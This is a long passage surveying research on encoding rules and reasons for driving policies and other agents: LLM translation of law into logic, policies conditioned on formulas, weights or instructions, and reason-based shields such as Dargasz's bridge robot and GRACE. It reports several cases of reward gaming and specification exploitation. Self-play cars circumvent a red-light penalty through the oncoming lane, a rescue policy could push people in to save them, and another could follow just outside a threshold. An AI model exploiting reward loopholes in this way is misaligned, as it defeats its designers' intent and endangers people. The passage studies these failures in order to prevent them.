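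Prolog has no built-in way to express time, so a different target language would help with the traffic light. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a system that translates German and international traffic rules into temporal logic. For conflicts between rules, *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses LLMs to translate legal text into a logic that marks obligations, permissions and prohibitions and lets one rule override another.

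A typical error in translating requirements into temporal logic is to swap the "if" and the "then", as several models did with one requirement in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026). "If the car crosses the line, the road is clear" is a sensible safety rule, but when reversed it requires the car to cross the line whenever the road is clear. Sentences with a regular structure were easier to translate, and the models perfectly translated one requirement that the researchers had rated hard.

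### A formula does not make a network follow logic

The main objection to structured reasons is that a neural network may not interpret a formula as the logic defines it. In Horty's theory, Out(line rule) cancels the line rule completely. A solver has to apply that definition, but a language model may treat "out" as a hint that the rule matters somewhat less.

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this gap using confidentiality agreements. Each of five models translated a contract clause and a claim about it into logical formulas. The Z3 solver then determined whether the clause implied the claim, contradicted it or left it open. The researchers also asked the same model to work out the solver's answer from the formulas.

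The models often classified the clause as settling the claim when the solver, given the same formulas, found that it did not. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B (28.6% excluding invalid inputs). The models had reached these answers informally, even though the answers looked like the results of formal reasoning.

Even so, the models' answers matched the human labels more often than the solver's did.

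| Model | Reads only the text | Reads the formulas | Solver runs the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

The solver can use only what the formulas contain, so if the translation leaves out a needed assumption, the solver can neither prove nor disprove the claim. A language model can fill the gap with background information about how contracts work. Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy, but two of the five models did worse with the formulas than with the text alone.

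A solver guarantees only that its verdict follows from the formulas, so a bad translation can produce a wrong verdict. Some translations in this experiment included obligations that were not in the contract. A network that reads formulas doesn't guarantee even that its verdict follows from them.

Renaming the symbols would test how a network uses them. If a designer replaced "solid line" with "P7" in every rule and fact, a solver would return the same verdict. If the same change altered a driving model's decision, the model must have been relying on what it had learned about solid lines and not only on the rules. That knowledge might be useful, but nobody could work out its effect from the formulas.

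### What prose can do, and how to combine the two

The German rules show why lawmakers and courts use prose. Twenty rulings concern a single road marking. One allows cargo to stick out over the line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and doesn't endanger oncoming traffic. Another allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases". No one can turn that phrase into a formula without listing the cases, but a language model can apply it to unlisted ones, such as a fallen tree or an approaching ambulance.

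The same flexibility can lead a model to make exceptions that nobody intended. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, adding a sentence about what other people thought of the narrator's behaviour shifted the verdicts. A passenger might similarly influence the car's decision by telling it that everyone overtakes here.

One way to combine the two is to keep the law in prose, have a language model translate it, have a person check the translation, and let a solver apply it. Because the person's time is scarce, *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into temporal logic, requires human help only when a translation is uncertain. With target success rates of 95%, 97% and 99%, it achieved 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2%, and needed help in fewer than 0.4% of cases. These results apply to instructions like those used to calibrate it, and court rulings could be much harder to translate.

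Wang and colleagues propose having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle an open question and show only those to a lawyer. In the cyclist case, one such assumption might be that 200 metres of visible empty road counts as "clear". The lawyer could judge that without reading the other formulas.

In GRACE, a language model can use all the information it has about the situation, but only to choose among actions that the explicit reasons permit. It therefore can't create new exceptions to the rules, provided the Guard assigns each action to the correct type.

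Human checking also has limits. Two people trained in formal reasoning disagreed on 19% of the contract examples they labelled, mostly about whether a claim needed an unstated assumption. Comparing decisions may be easier than comparing formulas. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) had nine language models turn the same legal provisions into trees of conditions joined by "and" and "or", then compared the decisions the trees encode. A reviewer of the line rule could look only at the scenes where two translations lead to different decisions, such as a cyclist at 13 km/h on a clear road, and say what the car should do.

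## Can a driving policy be trained to take priorities or rules as input?

Developers have trained driving policies to take numerical weights or instructions in words as input, and have used both to control simulated cars. A network can also take a formula as input. It won't follow the formula automatically, but developers can train it to by rewarding it when it does. The methods for formulas come from simpler tasks, such as guiding a robot between coloured regions.

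### How a policy learns to use an extra input

Let R be the specification that an operator wants the policy to follow. An encoder, usually a small neural network, turns R into a vector, e(R), which is a list of numbers. The policy then chooses its action from the observation o and this vector together:

a = π(o, e(R)).

The simplest way to combine the two lists is to join them end to end. A FiLM layer instead uses e(R) to scale and shift the features that the network has computed from the observation.

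In reinforcement learning, the training program draws a new R at the start of each episode and rewards the agent according to that R. A policy that ignored R would treat the solid line the same way whether the penalty for crossing it was large or zero, so it would lose reward in one case or the other. The encoder trains together with the policy and learns to preserve the differences in R that affect the reward. Afterwards, the operator can change R without retraining.

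Imitation learning lacks this pressure. In its standard form, behavioural cloning, the network learns to match what expert drivers did, given the observation and R. The most that R can reduce the network's average error is

I(A; R | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | O, R),

where H(A | O) is the uncertainty about the driver's action A given the observation O, and H(A | O, R) is what remains when R is also available. If drivers' actions don't depend on R once the observation is fixed, the two terms are equal and the best imitator can ignore R.

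Suppose 1,000 recordings show a car behind a cyclist on the same empty road. In half of them R ranks the line first and the driver stays behind, and in the other half R ranks the cyclist's discomfort first and the driver overtakes. An imitator that ignores R can do no better than give each action a probability of 50%, for an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69, per recording. One that uses R can bring the loss to zero. If R ranks discomfort first in only 10 of the 1,000 recordings, an imitator that ignores R can get its average loss down to 0.056, so it can score almost perfectly without learning to use R. If every driver stays behind whatever R is, ignoring R adds no loss.

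Ordinary driving data is often close to the last case, because the drivers never received R and someone attached it later. Even when R varies, the network may be able to infer it from the image. If R differs only between countries, the network can recognise the country from its road markings and copy the local habits, so editing R for one country would not change how the network drives there. If R is the same in every recording, training doesn't determine how the network responds to a different R.

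Reinforcement learning has the same problem with any input that doesn't affect the reward. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The cars could see accurate stop lines at junctions but received no penalty for crossing them. In each of 63 test scenes, two cars were on course to collide, one of them behind a stop line. Hiding the lines changed the yielding behaviour in only one scene, so the policy had apparently learned to drive without them.

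### Formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express an instruction such as "stay on your own side until the road is clear, then get past the cyclist":

¬cross U (clear ∧ F past).

Here U means "until" and F means "eventually". "Cross", "clear" and "past" are propositions, and a separate labelling function determines which of them are true at each moment.

LTL2Action (Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2021) uses a graph neural network to encode the formula's tree of operators and propositions. It simplifies the formula as the agent makes progress, so only "F past" remains once the road is clear. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* that the policy still has to learn what the temporal operators mean.

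*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) uses ordinary software for that job. The software converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states that tracks progress, and searches it for ways to satisfy the formula. It writes each one as a sequence of conditions to reach and to avoid. For the cyclist, the first step is to reach a moment when the road is clear and avoid crossing the line before then, and the second is to get past. A neural network encodes the sequence from last step to first, because the earliest steps matter most for the next action.

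Each training episode has a random sequence of steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the sequence, −1 for doing something the current step forbids, and 0 otherwise. The sequences become longer and more complex as the agent improves. When someone supplies a formula after training, the software lists the sequences that would satisfy it, and the policy follows the one with the highest estimated value. This lets the policy plan ahead. For example, if a formula requires reaching a green or yellow region and never entering a blue one, the policy can choose the region with the safer route.

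Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on complex formulas that it received only after training. They compared it with LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL, which learns to achieve one proposition at a time and combines these skills by searching the automaton. The table shows the average success rate for each simulated world.

| World | Tasks | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters on a grid | 5 | 62% | 94% | 99% |
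| Robot among coloured regions | 6 | 62% | 87% | 93% |
| Regions that can overlap | 5 | 59% | 58% | 97% |

DeepLTL generalises to new arrangements of familiar propositions. A car that had learned "cross", "clear" and "past" could follow a new formula that combines them, but a formula about school buses would require more training and a way to detect the buses.

Later work makes the representation more compact or more flexible. Suppose an agent has to make *a* true while *c* is false, and *b* and *d* don't matter. DeepLTL lists all four acceptable combinations, whereas the method of Jackermeier and colleagues encodes the single expression *a* ∧ ¬*c*. This helps the policy reuse what it has learned about *a* and *c* separately. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) takes the policy's input from automata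 whose states carry more information, and reports success on complex formulas that earlier methods fail on.

*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) adds parameters to propositions so that a policy can generalise across parameter values. In principle, a car trained with several speed thresholds for "slow cycle" could then adapt if a government raised the threshold in its slow-cycle exception from 16 to 20 km/h.

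Large numbers of propositions are a serious problem. *Jaxolotl* (2026) trained several methods with growing vocabularies but always tested them on tasks that used only the first eight propositions. All but one method got worse as the vocabulary grew, mainly because each proposition has to be linked to its own features in the observation. The strongest general method declined sharply beyond nine propositions. The one method that didn't get worse used a hand-designed input that reduced every region to something to reach or avoid. Traffic law needs far more than nine propositions, and a designer can't reduce a cyclist, a solid line and an ambulance to "avoid" without losing the differences between them.

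A success rate of 93% would also be far too low for a car. The penalty of −1 trains the agent to avoid forbidden actions, but the agent can still take them.

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) uses symbolic rules from the UK Highway Code to fine-tune and evaluate a vision-language-action model, but the finished policy doesn't take the rules as input. After imitation learning alone, the model obeyed the rule on safe speed only 43.6% of the time in one scenario, because the expert demonstrations didn't always obey it either. It kept a safe following distance in 75% to 87% of cases. Reinforcement learning then raised compliance with a rule on giving way to 100% in every condition tested.

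### Weights

Self-play is the most developed way to give a driving policy its priorities. Cars learn by driving among others controlled by the same network, without recordings of human drivers. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes training a policy this way at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow, where the cars drove 1.6 billion km in under 10 days.

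Each simulated driver receives a random set of reward weights, which the network gets as an input. Some drivers therefore avoid collisions at almost any cost, and others run red lights. The network doesn't see the other drivers' weights, so it also has to cope with unpredictable traffic. It takes 12 such settings, including these:

| Setting | Range in training | Value for cautious driving |
|---|---|---|
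| Penalty for a collision | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Penalty for harsh acceleration | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Weight on driving in the lane's direction | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Preferred offset from the lane's centre | −0.5 to 0.5 m | 0 m |

The weight on the lane's direction is the closest match to the rule about the double line. Suppose a car spends 6 seconds in the oncoming lane at 10 metres per second. With the related speed setting at its maximum, the reward formula subtracts about w × (1 + 10) for each second, where w is the weight. A cautious driver, with the highest weight, would lose 1.65 by overtaking, which is more than the reward of 1 for reaching a waypoint. A reckless driver, with the lowest weight, would lose only 0.0165.

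Gigaflow's policy beat the previous best scores on three driving benchmarks. With the cautious settings, its cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation. Training with varied weights can therefore produce a policy that drives well, but a test with fixed weights doesn't measure how well the weights control its driving.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran the policy with 200 random combinations of settings in several scenes and measured which settings best explained the differences between the resulting paths. The preferred offset from the lane's centre explained the most, followed by how close the car had to get to each waypoint. The penalties for collisions and red lights were not among the top six. Perhaps few of the scenes forced a choice between safety and progress, so changing those penalties had little effect.

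Sisask and colleagues built a smaller system on the same principle and checked more directly how its weights affected driving. Pairs of cars whose collision weights were both below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions. Cars with a low penalty for leaving the road did so more often, but above a weight of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raising the penalty made no further difference. This is reasonable if cars give up little by staying on the road, because a small penalty is then enough. It also means that doubling a weight won't necessarily double its effect.

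Raising a penalty's weight also doesn't help with violations that never trigger the penalty. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers examined in one benchmark, the car went around the stop line through the oncoming lane. Training had penalised crossing the line, but the line covered only the car's own lane, so this manoeuvre didn't trigger the penalty.

Taking reward weights as input may make a policy drive worse. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), a policy that received three reward weights, as in Gigaflow, scored 94.70% on a measure of success, while one without them scored 99.29%. A third policy, which received a different signal through FiLM layers, scored 99.41%, so an extra input need not reduce success. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes varied weights as highly effective for producing robust drivers,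 but notes that training is resource-intensive and that the range from which to draw the weights is hard to choose.

Developers often vary a policy's priorities more to diversify its training than to let anyone change them later. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a policy with random weights, including penalties for speeding and for driving against the lane's direction. The policy still takes these weights as input when it is in use, but they stay fixed at one "careful-driver" setting.

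### Driving instructions

Language is the most convenient input for a passenger, but driving data rarely includes detailed instructions. In *A Steerable Vision-Language-Action Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Gao, Glossop and colleagues used a language model to add them to recorded drives. The model received a basic description of each drive, together with the car's later speed and direction, and added details. For example, it expanded "The car rolls through the stop sign" to mention a slight right turn and gradual acceleration. They then trained a driving network to reproduce each drive from the camera image, the car's speed and the description.

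They measured how far the predicted path was from the real one. They also asked people who did not know which model had produced the path to judge whether it followed the instruction.

| Instructions | Average path error over 3 seconds | Followed, mixed sample | Followed, turns | Followed, speed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.97 m | 11 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Original descriptions | 1.77 m | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
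| Detailed descriptions | 1.75 m | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The detailed descriptions reduced the path error by only 2 centimetres, but with them the network followed about twice as many instructions to turn. Imitation error is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy uses its instructions. The model without instructions still "followed" 11 of the 20 in the mixed sample, presumably because the scene often leaves little choice. The samples are small, but the results fit the argument about ignored inputs, which is that a network gains more by using the words when they determine the action more closely.

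The 2026 version, *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues), divides the work between two models. The upper one receives the camera image, the car's recent speed and direction, and a route command such as "turn left". It writes a short description of the scene and then a detailed driving instruction, which the researchers call a meta-action. The lower model receives the image and the meta-action, and predicts the path. In symbols,

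(c, m) ~ π<sub>high</sub>(o, ℓ), then A ~ π<sub>low</sub>(o, m),

where ℓ is the route command, c the description of the scene, m the meta-action and A the path.

Gao and colleagues compared SteerVLA with SimLingo, a single model on which they based their own, using 220 simulated driving scenarios.

| System | Training labels | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Original meta-actions | 85.94 |
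| SteerVLA | Original meta-actions | 88.81 |
| SteerVLA | Detailed meta-actions and scene descriptions | 90.71 |

Splitting the system raised the score by 2.87 points, and the richer labels added another 1.90. The split also doubled the number of models, each with about a billion parameters, so some of the first gain may come from the added parameters. SteerVLA takes 2.51 seconds to respond, and a car moving at the cyclist's 13 km/h would travel about 9 metres in that time. The researchers tested it in a simulator and left speeding it up to later work.

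SimLingo instead deals with the shortage of variation by adding safe and unsafe paths that the expert didn't take, an approach called "action dreaming". This data can pair one scene with several instructions and a different path for each, so the network can't predict the path from the image alone. But generating it required exact information from the simulator, which recordings of real roads don't include. SteerVLA's labels require only the recorded drives, although each recording shows just one action per scene.

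The lower model in SteerVLA receives the image and the upper model's instruction, but not the description of the scene. Suppose the upper model records that the car has followed a cyclist closely for 24 seconds and outputs the instruction "move left and overtake cautiously". The 24 seconds can affect the path only by changing that instruction. This separation makes the lower model easier to train, and it means that any response to reasons must happen in the upper model.

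In the earlier system, passengers could address the upper model directly. When Gao and colleagues told it "I am carrying a cup of coffee, go slowly", the simulated car took a turn at reduced speed, and when they told it "I am in a rush to get to work!", the car turned sharply. The second prompt gives only a fact about the passenger, so the planner had to infer what that fact favoured. In CARE-Drive, GPT-4.1 responded to a passenger's hurry in the opposite way, by overtaking less. The coffee and hurry results are individual demonstrations without success rates, so they show that such prompts can work but not how often.

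### How close are these inputs to reasons?

A formula specifies what to achieve or avoid, usually without the fact that justifies doing so. For example, the solid line or a blind bend could justify "Do not cross until the road is clear", but the formula doesn't specify which. If road workers replaced the solid line with a broken one, the legal reason would no longer apply, but the bend would still matter. A designer could include the fact by writing "if the line is solid, do not cross", but this rule has no weight, so the cyclist's discomfort can't outweigh it.

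A reward weight sets how much a kind of event matters. The relevant fact, such as a red light, is in the observation, and the policy learns during training how to combine the two. The weight and the fact together are closer to a reason than either is alone. But each weight applies to every event of its kind for a whole episode, so an operator can't specify that a particular light is broken. Gigaflow also has no reward term for a cyclist's discomfort, and its policy has no memory, so it would need the time spent following the cyclist as an input.

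An instruction such as "move left and overtake cautiously" is the result of weighing reasons. The conflict between the line and the discomfort is already settled, and the model only has to carry out the instruction. A prompt about hot coffee instead supplies a fact that counts in favour of driving gently, but no weight for that fact and no limit on what it can justify.

### A proposal for training on structured reasons

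The following design is only a proposal. It would give the policy a set of structured reasons, each a record that refers to the scene. The same network would encode every record, and a second step would combine the encodings regardless of order, as DeepLTL does with sets of conditions. DeepLTL also suggests leaving the logic to software. A program could apply cancellations first and pass on only the reasons that still count, so the network wouldn't have to learn what "cancelled" means.

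Training would then reward each action according to the reasons in force. In the earlier example, the line has a weight of 3, the cyclist's discomfort 2, and the passengers' delay 1. Either overtaking or dropping back would relieve the cyclist's discomfort. The simulator runs the same empty road twice, once with the line in force and once with a legal exception that cancels it.

| Action | Line in force | Line cancelled |
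|---|---|---|
| Keep following at 10 metres | 0 | 0 |
| Drop back to 40 metres | 2 | 2 |
| Overtake | 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The camera image is identical in both runs, but the best action changes from dropping back to overtaking, so the policy can succeed in both only by using the records. Most driving scenes don't have this property, so training would require finding scenes in which the conflicting reasons are so closely balanced that changing one changes the best action.

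The program can change a weight, the law in force or a passenger's hurry without changing the image. To change a fact about the road, it has to simulate a different history. If it only changed "24 seconds" to "5 seconds", it would be training the policy on a false record.

This approach would have the same weaknesses as the existing methods. The *Jaxolotl* results suggest that training will become harder as the number of fact types grows. The policy may also exploit the way the program measures an action, as the cars in Tartu did with red lights. If "close following" means a gap of 10 metres or less, the car could earn the full reward by following at 10.1 metres, which would not help the cyclist.

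Designers who can write such a scoring formula could also use it directly. A conventional planner would generate several paths and choose the one with the highest score. A trained policy would only approximate that choice, so training would be worthwhile only if the policy reacted faster or anticipated other drivers better than the planner. Gigaflow provides some reason to expect this, because its policy learned to merge in dense traffic and reroute around obstructions without a separate planning module.

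## What happens when a set of reasons limits what a learning agent may do?

A shield removes forbidden actions from those a policy may choose. The policy doesn't have to be trained to obey it, so a designer can add reasons to a system whose network has never received reasons as input. Baum and colleagues, including Dargasz, designed a shield that works from a reason theory, and Dargasz later built and tested it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) reports good results on the training maps and much worse results when the maps change.

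### From facts to permitted movements

The delivery robot in Baum and colleagues' example moves on a grid with two shores joined by a narrow bridge. At each step it can move one square, stay still, or pull someone out of the water in an adjacent square. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, and they drown after a while if the robot doesn't help. If the robot steps onto a bridge square where someone is standing, that person falls in.

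Each state of this world has labels for the facts in the robot's two rules, B for a person on the bridge (a reason to wait) and D for a person drowning (a reason to rescue them). But "rescue" is a type of action, and the robot can only make movements. The researchers therefore treat each type as the set of all sequences of movements that would accomplish it from the current state. For an action type φ and a state s, they write T<sub>1</sub><sup>φ</sup>(s) for the set of first movements in those sequences. The robot then goes through five steps:

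1. It reads the labels and finds the rules whose facts hold.
2. It compares the first movements for the obligations in those rules. If no movement begins a way of meeting all of them, it records that they conflict.
3. It works out the proper scenarios, meaning the sets of rules that can bind together, and picks one at random if there are several.
4. It keeps only the movements that are in T<sub>1</sub><sup>φ</sup>(s) for every obligation φ in that scenario.
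5. The policy chooses among the movements that remain.

Suppose the robot is just north of the bridge, someone is standing on the square directly south of the robot, and someone else is drowning beyond them. The robot can begin a rescue only by choosing "down", but the obligation to wait allows every action except "down", so the obligations to rescue and to wait conflict.

| Priority between the rules | Scenario | Movements left |
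|---|---|---|
| None | Waiting rule or rescue rule, at random | Everything except down, or only down |
| Rescue ranked higher | Rescue rule | Only down |

If the robot waits and a judge objects that it should have rescued the drowning person, the robot ranks the rescue rule higher. The next time it faces the same situation, it moves down and pushes the person on the bridge into the water.

Two details of this procedure could cause trouble on a road. First, it compares only first movements. Suppose one rule requires a car to pass the cyclist and another requires it to be out of the opposite lane before a van arrives. Steering left can be the first step toward meeting either rule, since a car that pulls out can still pull back in. If the gap is too short to meet both, the procedure detects no conflict until the car is in the opposite lane.

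The second is how the robot learns priorities. The published algorithm ranks the rule in a correction above every rule the robot was acting on, including rules unrelated to the mistake. For example, if a judge complained that a car failed to signal while correctly making way for an ambulance, the algorithm would rank signalling above making way for ambulances, even though the car could have done both.

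### The agent that Dargasz built

Dargasz divided obligations into goals and constraints. Rescuing someone as quickly as possible is a goal, so when the rescue rule binds, a network trained for rescues takes over and chooses the one permitted movement. Not pushing anyone off the bridge is a constraint, so a shield blocks dangerous movements and a delivery network chooses among the rest.

To build the shield, Dargasz trained a third network to find the movement most likely to push someone in, and blocked any movement that it scored above 0.8. Every dangerous movement was certain to push someone in. Most scored close to 1, but three scored between 0.81 and 0.85, and a slightly higher threshold would have allowed them. The method also assumes that at most one movement is dangerous in any state, which is false if the robot is on the bridge between two people.

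The first test took place on a 7-by-7 grid. One person crossed the bridge, and another walked along the southern shore to a spot where they always fell in. The person who fell in would drown 15 steps later, but the robot couldn't see the countdown. The judge was a program with fixed rules that ranked rescuing people above not pushing them. After 100 episodes of the judge's feedback, the robot had learned both rules and which took priority.

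Dargasz compared this robot with one trained using an earlier method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which combines delivery and moral behaviour in a single reward. The method calculates how much weight the moral part needs so that the policy that earns the most reward is also the morally best one. A weight of 0.53 was enough from the usual starting position, but covering every position required about 3.5, because a robot one step from its destination needs a strong incentive to turn back. Each robot then completed 1,000 test runs.

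| | Reason-based robot | Single-reward robot |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs in which someone was in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed | 44 | 0 |

Both robots rescued everyone who fell in. The single-reward robot made more rescues because it had learned where the walker would fall in and waited there, while the reason-based robot often delivered its package before anyone fell in.

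The reason-based robot's 44 pushes match the 44 conflicts it detected. They were unnecessary, because the single-reward robot waited for the bridge to clear and still arrived in time. Dargasz defends the reason-based robot by arguing that the judge didn't know how long a person had before drowning, and that the single-reward robot had merely learned the hidden timing of one artificial world. That is a fair objection to relying on the single-reward robot elsewhere. But the obligation to rescue "as quickly as possible" also made the pushes inevitable, because even a one-step delay would violate it.

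Dargasz suggests splitting the obligation to rescue people in two. Rescuing people before they drown would rank first, not pushing anyone second, and rescuing people as soon as possible third. A robot with time to spare would then wait for the bridge to clear, though it would still need to estimate how much time it had.

### Who decides what counts as a rescue?

Baum and colleagues assume that someone has already listed the suitable first movements for every action type in every state. They leave learning which movements suit which action type to later work. Dargasz's networks did learn this, but from rewards that Dargasz wrote by hand, and the results differed from what the judge had in mind.

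The judge expected the robot to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the shield blocked only movements that would push someone. The judge also expected the robot to rescue whoever fell in first, but the rescue network sent the robot to the nearest person. In one scene, the robot pushed someone in on its way to a rescue and then rescued the person it had pushed before continuing. The judge objected to such behaviour even when the robot's reasoning matched the judge's, and the robot had to disregard those objections.

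An agent can also learn much worse behavior from its rewards. Dargasz rewarded the rescue network only when nobody was left in the water, because with a reward for each rescue it could have learned to push people in and then save them. The printed formula would also reward the network when the last person in the water drowned, since drowned people disappear from the map. The actual program must have worked differently, because later tests recorded many failed rescues.

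A car would need the same link for "leave the cyclist enough room". A correct reason theory can't prevent a bad decision if the network has learned the wrong movements for that phrase.

### Random outcomes and random choices

Dargasz then tested the same robot with random outcomes. Stepping onto an occupied bridge square now pushed the person into the water only half the time, and anyone in the water had a fixed chance of drowning at each step. All 1,000 runs in each test began with one person in the water and another blocking the bridge.

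| Chance of drowning at each step | People pushed | Successful rescues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 456 | 761 |
| 11% | 458 | 719 |
| 30% | 450 | 413 |

The robot always put the rescue first. Dargasz calls this moral robustness, because a change from 10% to 11% is too small to justify different behaviour. But the robot behaved the same way at 30%, when it pushed more people than it rescued. Fixed priorities prevent justified changes in behaviour as well as unjustified ones.

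In the first test, if the bridge would clear in one step, waiting would reduce the chance of a rescue by about a tenth. Over 1,000 runs, that would mean roughly 76 fewer rescues and about 456 fewer people pushed. At 30%, it would mean about 124 fewer rescues and 450 fewer pushes. So even someone who considers a failed rescue much worse than a push might prefer the robot to wait.

Dargasz recognises this limitation and proposes addressing it with Horty's rules about priorities. One rule would rank not pushing above rescuing if the robot could make a safe movement that kept the expected success of the rescue above some threshold. Another would reverse the ranking if no such movement existed. The threshold is a moral choice, so Dargasz wants the judge to help set it. For the car, a similar rule could specify how small the chance of meeting an oncoming vehicle must be before the cyclist's discomfort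 counts in favour of overtaking.

Picking at random between unranked reasons is useful during training because the judge corrects only wrong actions. If the robot picks at random each time the same two rules conflict, the chance that it has never picked the wrong one halves with each conflict and falls below 1 in 1,000 after ten. Those mistakes are harmless in a simulator, but a car should have its priorities settled before it drives near real cyclists.

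### What happens when the world changes?

A reason theory should apply in any world with the same kinds of facts. Dargasz checked whether the rest of the system would also carry over by training both robots in one version of the world and testing them in another. In the first pair of worlds, people fell in from the southern shore during training and from a bridge during testing. In the second pair, which had two bridges, a stationary person blocked the left bridge during training and the right one during testing.

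| Change | Reason-based robot | Single-reward robot |
|---|---|---|
| People fall in somewhere else | 99 rescues in 396 runs where someone fell in | 61 rescues in 791 such runs |
| The other bridge is blocked | 1,000 deliveries and 438 pushes | 477 deliveries and 195 pushes |

The reason-based robot did poorly in both tests, although nothing was wrong with its rules. In the first, its rescue network kept sending it to the old location. In the second, its theory still contained the rule against pushing, but the network behind the shield had not been trained on cases where someone stood on the right bridge, so it rated the crossing as safe. Inspecting only the rules and priorities would not have revealed either problem.

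The modular design did make repairs easier. A new rescue network fixed the first problem, whereas the single-reward robot needed a new weight and had to be completely retrained. The second problem took two repairs. After Dargasz retrained only the shield's network, the robot pushed nobody but delivered just 586 packages, because the delivery network still steered it toward the right bridge. Dargasz then retrained the delivery network with the new shield in place, and the robot made all 1,000 deliveries.

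Both robots were trained on a single layout each time, so more varied training might have prevented some of these failures. Dargasz makes the same point and presents the tests mainly as evidence that separate parts are easier to retrain.

On a larger map of 9 by 9 squares, with three bridges and four moving people, the reason-based robot delivered every package. It made 568 rescues in the 577 runs where someone was in the water, and pushed 40 people in 40 conflicts. These results could not be compared with the single-reward method because the calculation of its moral weight had not finished after two hours.

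This test enlarged the map but kept the same two rules. Baum and colleagues find proper scenarios by checking every subset of the rules, and 20 rules have more than a million subsets. A system can ignore rules whose conditions don't hold, but many rules could still apply at once at a busy junction.

### GRACE and language-model agents

The robot can make only a few movements, but an agent built on a language model can write any text or call any program it has access to, so nobody could list all the suitable first steps. GRACE, which Jahn and colleagues proposed in January 2026, instead describes permitted behaviour with formulas. Each formula, such as "report the risk of harm", is true of some courses of action and false of others.

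The formulas go to the agent before it decides. If o is the current observation and Φ the list of permitted action types, the three modules work in sequence:

Φ = MoralModule(o), a′ = DecisionModule(Φ, o), a = Guard(a′, Φ, o).

Here a′ is the action the Decision-Making Module proposes, and a is the action the Guard allows. Each module also has its own memory. In the therapy assistant example, the Moral Module might permit reporting a risk of self-harm, and the Decision-Making Module might propose calling a certain number. The Guard could then reject the call because the number doesn't belong to an emergency service.

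The Moral Module can also pass on its justification, including the relevant facts, the rules and the inference steps. Jahn and colleagues want to avoid "Kafkaesque" situations in which an agent can't readily learn why its actions are impermissible. However, they make the justification optional and leave it out of their equation for the Decision-Making Module.

The justification could help a driving model plan ahead. The instruction to stay behind the cyclist doesn't specify whether the reason is the solid line or an approaching van. If the model also receives the reason, it can prepare to overtake where the line ends or once the van has passed.

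A plain list of permitted action types can also leave out whether the types are alternatives or must all be satisfied together. As Jahn and colleagues define it, the Guard accepts an action that fits any type on the list. This works when the types are alternatives, such as reporting the risk of self-harm or respecting the patient's wish that nobody intervene. But if a car must both leave the cyclist enough room and stay on its own side of the line, the Guard would accept an action that met only one of these requirements. Baum and colleagues' shield avoids this by requiring a movement that meets every obligation in the chosen scenario. GRACE could do the same if the Moral Module passed on groups of obligations and the agent had to satisfy everything in one group.

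The list can also drop an obligation that should still count, as Horty's logic did with the solid line. In the therapy example, the rule about reporting harm removes location privacy from the list, and location privacy stays off even if the assistant decides to respect the patient's wish and report nothing.

GRACE improves on how Dargasz's robot handles criticism. When a human adviser objects to an action, the Moral Module checks whether the behaviour the adviser wanted was already on the list of permitted behaviours. If it wasn't, the reason theory needs changing; otherwise, the fault lies in how the other modules carried it out.

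All of this is still a design, illustrated with an imaginary assistant. Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept programs that Dargasz released in January 2026, *rbama* for reinforcement learning and *guardiance* for language models. They say the programs show the approach is feasible, but they give no measurements. They are developing a full version and plan to test how much it reduces performance, how reliably it follows norms, and whether it can learn from real human overseers.

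### Supervisors that judge or advise

Emery Neufeld and colleagues had already built a "normative supervisor", which also blocks actions using rules that allow for exceptions. They tried it on a version of the video game Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts. Dargasz points out that the supervisor's designers have to supply all the norms in advance, and that it enforces only constraints. The supervisor could stop a robot from pushing someone off a bridge, but couldn't make the robot abandon a delivery to save someone.

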